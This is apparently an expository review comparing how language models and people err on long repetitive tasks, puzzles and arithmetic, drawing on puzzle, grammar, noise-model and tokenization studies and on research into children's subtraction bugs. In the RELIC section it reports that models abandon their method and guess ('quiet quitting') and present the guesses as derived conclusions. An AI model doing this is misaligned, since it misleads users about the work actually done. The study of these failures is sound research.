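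The text questions in Humanity's First Exam are more directly relevant to reasoning, but few of the families resemble the problems in most reasoning studies. Three families cover basic arithmetic and two cover cause and effect. Another 13 test whether a model can follow strict instructions, such as avoiding something it would normally write.

### How consistent people are

People also get some of these questions wrong. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but according to Faisal they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which implies that more than a third of the seeds received one wrong answer. The top models scored higher, at 96% to 98%, but their scores also cover the variations.

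The choice of questions also favours people. The exam excludes seeds that two of the four raters missed and includes only seeds that at least one model missed. Models would probably compare better with people on a random set of easy questions.

The raters' 90.8% is not comparable with the models' 85.8%, because the first is for one answer and the second is for 16. If a rater's errors fell at random, the rater would answer all 16 questions correctly in only about 21% of families. The true figure is probably higher, since people's errors are likely to cluster too, but it would have to be measured. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because a model starts afresh each time, while a person who has just counted the mugs will remember the answer, right or wrong. Giving people the four versions on different days would reduce this problem.

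## Long repetitive tasks

Some tasks are long only because one simple step has to be repeated many times. A model that gets the first hundred steps right can evidently do the step, so a failure soon afterwards needs another explanation. The careless adder shows that accuracy can fall as a task gets longer even when the method is right. Large models are harder to interpret because their accuracy on such tasks often drops suddenly from nearly perfect to zero, which looks more like losing the method than carelessness.

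### Four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.
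- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue pieces swap sides along a row with one empty space. A piece can slide forward or jump over one piece of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

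The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude were tested alongside versions that don't write long chains of thought. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, scores fell to that level at around eight disks, which take at least 255 moves to solve.

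The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. Then they began to write less, although most were far from their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Supplying an algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following a procedure should be easier than discovering one, and they concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps. That conclusion is reasonable for Tower of Hanoi, where the recursive procedure they supplied determines every move. The procedure for Checker Jumping is only to try each possible move and back up from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so the result is weak evidence about how well models carry out steps.

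In Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, the models usually made their first mistake after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. Claude solved the five-disk version almost every time, but in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, it typically went wrong at the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

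### Objections and reruns

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply credited mostly to the model Claude Opus, objected that the tests measured limits of the experiment. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks but 82,000 for 13, which is over the token limit. In another person's rerun, a model had written that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. River Crossing also has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but the scoring program counted those puzzles as failures.

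The last objection is correct. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and Tower of Hanoi to at most 12 disks. The token limit explains much less, because an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen argues instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain an unfinished list of moves, but in the eight-disk puzzle the models typically made a wrong move after only 40 or 50 moves.

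Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were right, though there were few trials. This shows that the models know the algorithm, which is in many programming textbooks, but not that they can carry it out for hundreds of moves, which was the ability in dispute.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. Splitting the task this way also adds a difficulty, because a model that receives a half-finished puzzle must work out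 how far along it is.

The River Crossing results were very different. Gemini had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. The five-pair puzzle takes far fewer crossings, but it has few solutions, and none follows an obvious pattern. Gemini could therefore repeat a simple routine for about 200 crossings, and the number of crossings alone is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

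### From a procedure to a guess

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer case of models abandoning a method. Models were given a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings, and asked whether it could produce a particular string. In a tiny example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become t43, t51, t66 and t72 respectively. These rules produce the string "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The real test used 200 randomly generated grammars, some with hundreds of rules, and strings of up to 50 symbols. It is very unlikely that any model had seen these grammars before.

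The best of the eight models, o3, scored 70%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63% and o4-mini 59%, while the others were near chance. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

A reliable way to answer is to try every way of splitting the string and check which rules could produce each piece. The work grows roughly with the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. But the models' token use peaked at about a tenth of the token limit, on strings of roughly 4 to 12 symbols depending on the model, and then fell on longer strings.

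Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often derived the string from the rules or showed that this was impossible. On longer strings, they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features, such as the string's length. The change came at about the lengths where token use began to fall. GPT-5's labels agreed with the majority of human judges on 83% of 62 sampled answers, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the models probably did guess more on longer strings. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but Petty and colleagues infer from the falling token counts that these models also start guessing, and call this "quiet quitting".

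The answers changed in a way that random slips wouldn't produce. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini answered yes for nearly every string of 50 symbols, a shortcut that produces predictable errors. GPT-4.1 mostly answered no at every length.

Giving up may still be reasonable on the longest strings. Going from 8 symbols to 50 multiplies the work by about 240, so a model that used a tenth of its limit on 8 symbols would need 24 times its limit on 50. But it could have continued up to about 17 symbols before reaching that limit. The models failed by switching to guessing before they had to, and they often presented the guess as a conclusion. The prompt encouraged this by requiring a yes or no answer.

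Petty and colleagues also fine-tuned two small Gemma models on grammars, strings and correct answers, but the models did not improve. The training answers contained no intermediate steps, however, and probably no fixed-depth transformer can answer this kind of question without such steps when the strings are long enough.

### Small errors that cross a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli think that the collapse on repetitive tasks can happen without the model changing its method. They start with an imaginary transformer that does a task perfectly. At each step of an addition, for example, it attends only to the two digits in the current column and the carry. A real model also puts a little attention on digits that don't matter, and each of these adds a small error to the list of numbers from which the model picks its next token.

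If the total error is small, the correct token is still the closest match, so the model writes it and the error doesn't affect the output. If the error passes a threshold, another token becomes the closest match and the model writes that instead. Because writing discrete tokens corrects small errors completely, accuracy can stay near 100% for a while before it falls.

The errors grow with the length of the task because the model can pick up more irrelevant tokens. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, so their total would grow with the square root of the length. But a long number repeats the same ten digits, so the same mistake can recur in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli therefore assume that the typical error grows in proportion to the length, *c*.

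The formula for accuracy, *a*, needs two more quantities. The number of error directions, *q*, is roughly the number of independent ways in which the output can drift towards a wrong token. The noise rate, *r*, measures how large the errors are compared with the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli look at the largest error that arises anywhere in an answer, and assume that its component in each direction follows a bell curve centred on zero. The accuracy is the chance that this largest error stays below the threshold:

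*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here γ(*s*, *x*) is the area under the curve *t*ˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ between *t* = 0 and *t* = *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the area from zero to infinity, so their ratio is a probability. The average squared error is *rc*² times the squared threshold, so the two are equal when the length *c* is 1/√*r*.

With two error directions, the formula simplifies. The curve is e⁻ᵗ, the area up to *x* is 1 − e⁻ˣ, and *x* is 1/(*rc*²), so the accuracy is *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). The table compares this accuracy, for *r* = 0.0001, with that of a careless solver that has a constant error rate per step and the same accuracy at length 100.

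| Length | Threshold formula, *q* = 2 | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

Someone who tested only lengths 50 and 200 would see a model go from nearly perfect to failing, even though its method and noise rate were the same at both lengths.

For very long tasks, *x* is close to zero, so e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 from 0 to *x*. The area is then about *x* raised to the power *q*/2, divided by *q*/2. Since *x* is proportional to 1/*c*², accuracy falls in proportion to 1/*c* raised to the power *q*. (The paper's main text gives the power as 2*q*, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with *q*.) With *q* = 2, accuracy is about 1/(*rc*²), so doubling the length cuts accuracy to a quarter. With a constant error rate, accuracy eventually falls much faster, because each further stretch of the same length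 multiplies accuracy by the same fraction.

### Eight tasks and three models

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. They fitted *r* and *q* separately for each task and model. The table gives 1/√*r* from their fits, the length at which the formula predicts accuracy between about 55% and 75%.

| Task (unit of length) | Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Pro |
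|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (items) | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| Repeatedly multiplying and adding small numbers (steps) | 102 | 45 | 132 |
| Choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum (items) | 88 | 51 | 82 |
| Tower of Hanoi (moves) | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Plain addition (digits) | 16 | 16 | no fit |
| Addition by a prescribed procedure (digits) | 24 | 32 | 21 |
| Binary addition (digits) | 11 | 15 | 14 |
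| Multiplication by 7,869 (digits) | 7 | 8 | 11 |

In the Tower of Hanoi task, the models had to list the first *c* moves for ten disks. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised list of moves would not work. The prompt supplied a rule that gives each move directly. For instance, to find which disk moves on move 12, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The rightmost 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk moves around the pegs in a fixed direction, so the rule determines its destination too.

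Accuracy still collapsed as the list grew, and the decline fit the formula. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence of accumulated noise, since the rule left the models nothing to work out. Shojaee and colleagues had seen much the same failure and interpreted it as an inability to follow logical steps. On both interpretations, the models often fail to execute a procedure they have been given. The disagreement is over whether the models were following the procedure when they failed, and a score for the whole list can't show whether they were.

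The formula also fitted nearly all the other cases well, but it failed completely on plain addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed each step: split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair, carry, and reverse the result. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

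If Pro was switching methods, this is the result that matters most for whether models reason robustly, because its method of adding depended on something that shouldn't matter. But the new prompt also made the model write the digits out as a list, which probably gave each digit its own token. Irregular tokens could instead have caused the erratic pattern. Giving Pro the separated digits without a procedure would help distinguish these explanations.

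### What a good fit can identify

A model without attention noise could produce the same curve. Suppose it carries out a procedure perfectly up to some length and guesses on anything longer, as the GPT-4.1 models seemed to do with grammars, and suppose this length varies from problem to problem. If it is above 50 for 98% of problems, above 100 for 63% and above 200 for 22%, the model's accuracy will match the *q* = 2 column exactly. Scoring more answers as right or wrong would not distinguish this model from one with attention noise, but examining the wrong answers might. Noise should produce an isolated wrong token in a long correct stretch, while guessing should produce a short chain of thought and an answer that is wrong in many places.

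The fits also don't settle whether errors reinforce each other or partly cancel. Raju and Netrapalli found that assuming partial cancellation, so that errors grow with the square root of the length, fitted equally well on average. They prefer to assume that errors reinforce each other because the resulting values of *q* are easier to interpret, but some of these values are still odd. On the task of repeatedly multiplying and adding, *q* was 14 for Flash, 3 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1 for Pro, although the possible wrong answers were the same for all three. For Pro's prescribed addition, *q* was 0.56, which can't be a literal count of the directions in which a model can go wrong.

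An experiment that changed the prompt gives the attention account better support. If stray attention causes the errors, labelling each digit should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash treat numbers as polynomials, so that a power of *x* marked each digit's place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Pro did with the ordinary prompt, and its value of 1/√*r* rose from 7 to 16 digits. Zhou and colleagues' matching letters had similarly helped small networks add. However, the polynomial prompt also included an instruction to check conversions carefully, which may account for some of the gain.

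Accuracy can also fall faster than it would with a constant error rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes are in the context, and that larger models are no better in this respect. Thinking before answering reduced the effect. If one wrong move already counts as failure, later mistakes can't lower the score further, but the effect could still matter inside a chain of thought, where a model might otherwise have recovered from an early mistake.

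### Noise that repeats itself

In this account, "noise" means error that varies with the problem, even among problems of the same length, rather than by chance. The model's attention weights are fixed, so the same input always produces the same error. Raju and Netrapalli say that the temperature setting plays no role in their analysis.

This weakens one of Shojaee and colleagues' arguments. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero and it still collapsed, with 0% accuracy at eight disks, compared with 18% at the normal setting. They concluded that random sampling over a long answer doesn't cause the collapse. That seems right, but errors of the kind Raju and Netrapalli describe would remain at temperature zero.

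This account also makes it harder to use repeated attempts to tell a shortcut from a noisy procedure, because a model with the right method could fail the same problem every time, and a majority vote wouldn't help. In practice, a reasoning model at a normal temperature writes a different chain of thought on each attempt, which changes the context and probably the error too. Relabelling the disks would be a safer test.

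### What the noise account leaves unexplained

The formula takes the length of the task as given and doesn't include how much a model writes, so it can't explain why models wrote fewer tokens as the puzzles and grammars grew. Raju and Netrapalli limit their claims to tasks that a simple repeated procedure can solve, which excludes the grammar task and the harder River Crossing puzzles because both require search. But token use also fell in Tower of Hanoi, which is one of their own tasks.

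The first mistakes in Tower of Hanoi only partly fit the account. If every move carried a 2% risk of a mistake, the first would come after about 50 moves on average, but Claude would have solved the 31-move puzzle only about half the time. It nearly always solved it, so the risk must rise as the solution proceeds or with the number of disks, as the threshold formula implies. However, Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the ten-disk solution. If noise depended only on the number of moves, the first mistakes should come at about the same point in both puzzles. With 25 attempts per size, chance may explain some of the difference, but Claude may also have approached the puzzle differently when it looked bigger.

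The account also doesn't explain why the noise rate *r* takes the values it does. Fitted to Raju and Netrapalli's Tower of Hanoi results for DeepSeek-R1, the formula predicts about 0.2% accuracy at 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues measured 18% for the same model on the ordinary eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves. The two prompts differed in several ways, including the algorithm they supplied, so the gap has no single clear cause. Raju and Netrapalli had also shuffled the labels to make the puzzle unfamiliar. If unfamiliar material raises *r*, a model could follow the formula perfectly on every task and still depend on its training distribution. Measuring *r* on familiar and unfamiliar versions of one task, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, would show whether unfamiliarity raises it.

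The strongest evidence against evenly spread noise comes from *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), which gave the model the solution strategy for two of the puzzles. In one set-up, the model made each move in a separate request that contained only the current position, so a long history could not interfere. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. A noisy procedure would produce errors like these, and voting on each move removes most of them.

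In Checker Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces of each colour it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 pieces. Every request described a board of the same length, so length can't explain why some moves were so much harder. Voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces of each colour, but only from 0% to 16% with 12, because the most common answer on the hard moves was wrong.

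Pushkin and Abbé got further by having the model write the next eight moves instead of one whenever its votes disagreed, then combining the predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour 76% of the time. Noise can build up more in a longer answer, and o4-mini became slightly less accurate on the easy moves, but it became more accurate on the hard ones. The hard moves were also mostly different for each model, so their difficulty probably comes more from what the model had learned than from the puzzle itself.

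## How people go wrong in arithmetic

Few studies of language models give the same problems to people, so it's hard to say what errors a competent reasoner would make. Written arithmetic is a good place to look, because psychologists have collected children's mistakes in it since at least the 1920s.

Researchers divide arithmetic mistakes into slips and bugs. A slip is an unintended error by someone who knows the correct method, such as writing 5 for 7 − 3. A bug is a systematic error that comes from following a wrong version of the method. Brown and Burton took the word "bug" from programming in a 1978 study. A program with a small fault may give right answers most of the time, but a problem that triggers the fault will get the same wrong answer every time.

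Suppose a pupil always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 148 − 23, this gives 125, which is right. For 143 − 28, the pupil should borrow by taking 1 from the 4 in the tens column and adding 10 to the 3. Instead, the pupil takes 3 from 8 and writes 125, although the right answer is 115. This pupil will get the right answer to every subtraction that doesn't require borrowing.

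A bug predicts both which sums a pupil will get wrong and the digits the pupil will write. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, accept that a bug exists only if it can produce a pupil's answers to an entire test. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, gives the example of a pupil who skips over a zero when borrowing and takes the 1 from the next column. The bug predicts that this pupil will correctly answer 198 for 315 − 117, but will write 98 instead of 188 for 305 − 117.

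Without such a prediction, a bug can look like carelessness. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his errors were random. When a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the other digit. He still got small sums such as 17 + 8 right, perhaps by counting on his fingers. On a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

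Marks alone don't reveal bugs either. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, reports that 107 of the 1,325 pupils who took Brown and Burton's subtraction test had a bug in borrowing from zero. The test had 15 sums, and these pupils got all six that required borrowing from zero wrong, so they would have looked like any other pupils who scored 60%.

### Wrong rules that fit the lessons

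Some bugs give the right answer to every kind of problem a pupil has been taught so far. For example, a pupil may always borrow from the leftmost column. In a two-digit problem such as 65 − 19, that is also the next column to the left, so the pupil gets the right answer, 46. No number of two-digit problems could therefore expose the bug. But in 365 − 109, the pupil borrows from the 3 instead of the 6 and writes 166, although the right answer is 256.

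VanLehn traces the mistake of always borrowing from the leftmost column to the way borrowing is taught. Every subtraction curriculum VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-digit problems only, which fit both "borrow from the next column" and "borrow from the leftmost column". Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained networks on three of the four possible pairs of operations, a shortcut fit all the training examples.

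This explanation assumes that children work out the rules from examples. VanLehn (1985) argues for this in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, against the common view that pupils learn arithmetic by understanding the teacher's explanation. The textbooks fit this argument, as they consist mostly of worked examples and exercises, with very little explanation.

But the examples don't fully determine which wrong rule a pupil will learn. Two-digit subtraction problems also fit the rule "borrow from the tens column". A pupil who had learned that rule would solve 1,365 − 910 by taking 1 from the 6 to help the hundreds column. VanLehn had never seen a pupil do this, and several experts in diagnosing errors thought nobody ever would. Children apparently find some rules more natural than others.

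### What pupils do when they get stuck

Brown and VanLehn's Repair Theory explains how a gap in a pupil's knowledge can cause a bug. The pupil has never learned some step of the method, or has forgotten it. On certain sums, the remaining steps then call for something the pupil can't do or believes is not allowed, which Brown and VanLehn call an impasse. A computer program would usually stop there, but a pupil tends to improvise a way past it, called a repair.

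For example, a pupil who is missing the rule about when to borrow will try to take 8 from 3 in 143 − 28 and get stuck. Brown and VanLehn describe four possible repairs:

| Repair | Answer to 143 − 28 |
|---|---|
| Skip the column | 12, followed by a blank |
| Give up on the sum | None |
| Swap the two digits | 125 |
| Decide that taking 8 from 3 leaves nothing | 120 |

In column subtraction, a pupil who swaps the digits when the top one is smaller produces the smaller-from-larger bug. Another repair is to write zero, which makes sense if the pupil thinks of objects, because someone who has three apples and loses as many as possible has none left.

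To test the theory, Brown and VanLehn wrote out subtraction as 12 rules, deleted rules, and worked out what each repair would produce. Three of the deletions and these four repairs led to 11 procedures, eight of which researchers had seen pupils use. The theory also includes "critics", which reject repairs with implausible results, such as a gap in the middle of an answer. The critic that rejects gaps rules out a procedure that experts think no pupil would use, but it also wrongly rules out leaving a blank instead of borrowing, which some pupils do.

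Some missing steps don't lead to an impasse. In 207 − 128, a pupil may change the 0 to a 9 but forget to take 1 from the 2. The rest of the subtraction still looks possible, so the pupil carries on and writes 179 instead of 79.

VanLehn later combined Repair Theory with an account of how pupils learn from lessons, and turned both into a computer model. The model predicted 49 subtraction bugs. The test papers contained 76, of which the model had predicted 25, so it explained only a third of them. It also suggested new bugs to look for, and six of these turned up in the papers, which VanLehn and two other analysts had already searched thoroughly. This is stronger evidence for the model than the number of matches alone, because a theory that can predict many bugs will match some by luck.

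Repair Theory also predicted that pupils would switch between bugs, because a pupil who gets stuck in the same place may choose a different repair each time. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) shows a test paper on which this happened. The pupil seems to have learned to borrow from a column that is both the next one and the leftmost, and in longer sums no such column exists. The pupil didn't take the 1 from anywhere on three sums, took it from the leftmost column on seven, and took it from the next column on two, which is correct, so even a right answer may come from a lucky repair.

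### How common bugs are, and how long they last

Burton wrote a program called Debuggy that looks for the set of known bugs that best explains a pupil's answers. VanLehn used it on tests from 1,013 pupils learning subtraction. In a separate study, 67 third-graders (aged about eight or nine) took two similar tests on consecutive days with no teaching in between. VanLehn analysed these 134 papers by hand as well.

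| Diagnosis | 1,013 pupils, by program | 134 papers, by program | 134 papers, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Slips only | 20% | 31% | 46% |
| Bugs, sometimes with slips | 34% | 26% | 26% |
| Bugs that changed during the test | – | – | 10% |
| Undiagnosed | 37% | 33% | 8% |

The program couldn't recognise bugs that changed during a test, and it left about a third of the pupils' papers undiagnosed. VanLehn says this was mainly because these pupils made too many slips. A human analyst could compare matching sums on the two tests, which made slips easier to find. However, VanLehn admits that an analyst, unlike the program, may hope to find errors that support the theory. Some errors remained puzzling, while others had ordinary explanations, such as copying from a neighbour.

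Brown and Burton's earlier results were similar. According to Schoenfeld, one bug from their list explained every answer on more than 20% of students' papers, and another 20% were strongly but not perfectly consistent with a single bug. Schoenfeld also says that bugs explained more than 40% of the errors, but this may be a loose description of the same figures, which count papers, not errors.

Bugs become less common as pupils learn more of the method. They affected more than half of pupils early in third grade and about a quarter near the end, and older pupils mostly made slips. Part of this is to be expected, because the younger children were tested on steps they had not yet been taught.

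The two-day study also shows how unstable bugs are:

| From one day to the next | Pupils |
|---|---|
| No errors on either test | 3 |
| Correct method both days, with different slips | 32 |
| Same bugs both days, with different slips | 3 |
| Stuck in the same places, with different repairs | 12 |
| Stuck in a place on one day but not the other | 13 |
| Undiagnosed | 4 |

Of the 28 pupils with a diagnosed fault in their method, only three had the same bugs on both days. A pupil who uses a shortcut may therefore not repeat the same wrong answer. For the 12 pupils who changed their repairs, the type of sum they got wrong was a better clue than the digits they wrote. Even that clue is unreliable for the other 13, whose difficulties came and went in ways VanLehn's theory couldn't explain. An answer that changes between attempts is therefore weak evidence that a person knows the right method.

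### How often people slip

Debuggy's results allow a rough estimate of how often pupils slip. Among the 1,013 pupils, 98 made no errors and 198 made only slips, so about a third of those who seemed to know the method finished the test without a slip. If they all had the same chance of a slip on each of the 20 sums, that chance would have been about 5%. For a three-digit sum, this would be slightly under 2% per column, not far from the 3% assumed for the careless adder.

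The real rate was probably higher. The estimate leaves out the undiagnosed group, which included many of the pupils who slipped most, and it also leaves out slips that pupils corrected as they worked. The figure is for children who were still learning, so it can't be used as a standard for adults. VanLehn points out that experts slip too, and attributes this to noise in how people process information, not to gaps in what they know.

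If that is right, slips should become more likely when a sum has more steps or the person is distracted. They should be especially likely in mental arithmetic, because a person has to remember the carry and the digits already worked out, which written arithmetic leaves on the page. Bugs should depend much less on these conditions. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will do so even in a quiet room with plenty of time.

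The evidence from children is less clear. *Errors in multi-digit arithmetic and behavioral inattention in children with math difficulties* compared 291 third- and fourth-graders with and without learning difficulties. Teachers' ratings of the children's inattention were related, as expected, to errors in basic number facts, but also to procedural bugs. Inattentive children may miss the lessons that would have corrected a bug, or they may sometimes lose track of a step and make an error that looks like a bug. So a link with inattention isn't enough to show that an error is a slip.

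### How to recognise a slip

Repeating the sum is a better test, as it was for telling the careless adder from the neighbour-checker. Someone who slips at random on 5% of sums would get the same sum wrong twice only about once in 400 times, while a pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug will get 125 again and feel reassured. Checking by a different method can expose the bug as well as a slip, since 125 + 28 is 153, not 143. To tell which it was, the person should repeat the sum using the original method.

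A person who has made a slip can usually state the correct rule and point out where they broke it, while a pupil with a bug is more likely to describe the wrong rule, because they followed it on purpose. Stating the correct rule is weaker evidence of a slip in language models, since they can often write a correct program for a procedure they fail to carry out themselves.

People can know the correct rule without understanding why it works. VanLehn gave five adults who were competent at arithmetic nine tasks that required them to adapt the usual methods, such as adding from left to right or finding a way to do 53 − 26 that adds 1 to the 2 instead of taking 1 from the 5. One adult couldn't do any of the tasks, and the other four could do only some. Some adults evidently add and subtract competently by following steps they can't explain or adapt, though five people are too few to show how common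 this is.

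## How language models go wrong in arithmetic

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues sorted models' wrong answers to addition problems by their digits, because accuracy alone doesn't show what went wrong. They generated 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers equally long, and gave all 10,000 to seven systems: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without the ability to run code. The prompt asked for just the answer, and the other prompts they tried gave no clear improvement. They don't state how much hidden reasoning the models could do before answering.

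Every system except the one with code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits.

### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Most of the errors were of two kinds. One is the misalignment error, in which the model adds two numbers with their digits shifted against each other. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that treats the first number as if it had an extra zero at the end adds 5555550 and 123456 and gets 5679006.

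A close-carry error is a wrong decision about a carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In 362 + 231, the tens add up to 9, so nothing should carry into the hundreds and the answer is 593. A model that carries anyway writes 693. The opposite mistake is failing to carry from a column that adds up to 10, as the neighbour-checker does when it gives 302 for 147 + 255.

Misalignment errors and close-carry errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude made mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors.

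The labels are unlikely to come from chance matches. Bie and colleagues counted a misalignment error only if at least the first six digits matched a shifted sum, which random digits would do about 0.002% of the time. They counted a close-carry error only if the first wrong digit from the left was next to a column that summed to 9 or 10 and was off by one in the direction a mistaken carry would produce. About 19% of columns are close carries and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits, so a random wrong digit would pass about 2% of the time.

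The method is less informative about the rest of the answer, which may contain further mistakes. It also leaves over a third of GPT-5's errors unexplained. Some models often gave answers that were at least 50% longer than the correct one, and sometimes thousands of digits long.

### Tokens of three digits

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 60-digit number becomes 20 full tokens, while a 61-digit number has one digit left over at the end. The leftover tokens seem to make it harder for GPT-5 to keep the two numbers in a problem aligned.

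Other models provide a useful comparison:

| Model | Digits per token | Most common shift | Errors explained by either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 3 places | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 3 places | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 place | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 1 place | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1 place | 55.6% |

(The token sizes for Claude and the Gemini models are inferences, partly from how the companies' software counts tokens.) These models typically shifted a number by exactly one token. The misalignment rates of Claude and GPT-4o rose and fell with a period of three digits, while those of the single-digit models didn't. Three-digit tokens may still help, since the single-digit models tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

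A 60-digit sum is no easier than a 59-digit one, so carelessness can't explain why GPT-5 does better on the 60-digit sum. GPT-5's accuracy therefore depends partly on something unrelated to addition.

An older model, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, showed a much more extreme effect. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave it addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the model received the first number as the tokens 830, 208 and 0, and the second as 352, 945 and 6, while the answer divides into 118, 315 and 36. Because the answer is one digit longer, its tokens cover different columns from those of the two numbers.

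When the correct sum had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8% of sums right. Apart from a couple of invalid answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. The wrong digits followed no clear pattern, with only a slight tendency to be off by one.

Writing numbers with commas makes the tokenizer group digits from the right, so that the groups line up. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a mixed set of sums from 76% to 98%, and GPT-4's from 84% to 99%. Unusual separators such as "#" worked nearly as well, so the gain didn't come from the familiarity of commas. GPT-3.5 could also insert the commas itself and then add the numbers almost as accurately as when the commas were supplied. It therefore had a workable method for addition, but the default grouping of digits kept it from using that method reliably.

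Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token arrives. GPT-3.5 evidently handled carries within a token better than carries between tokens.

### Are the carry errors random?

If close-carry errors are slips, a mistake at one column shouldn't affect the chance of a mistake at the next. Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. They used their version of LeCun's formula, with the same error rate *p* at every close carry, and set *p* to match each model's overall accuracy. They compared the predicted and actual distributions of the number of close carries a model got right before its first mistake. The two often matched closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

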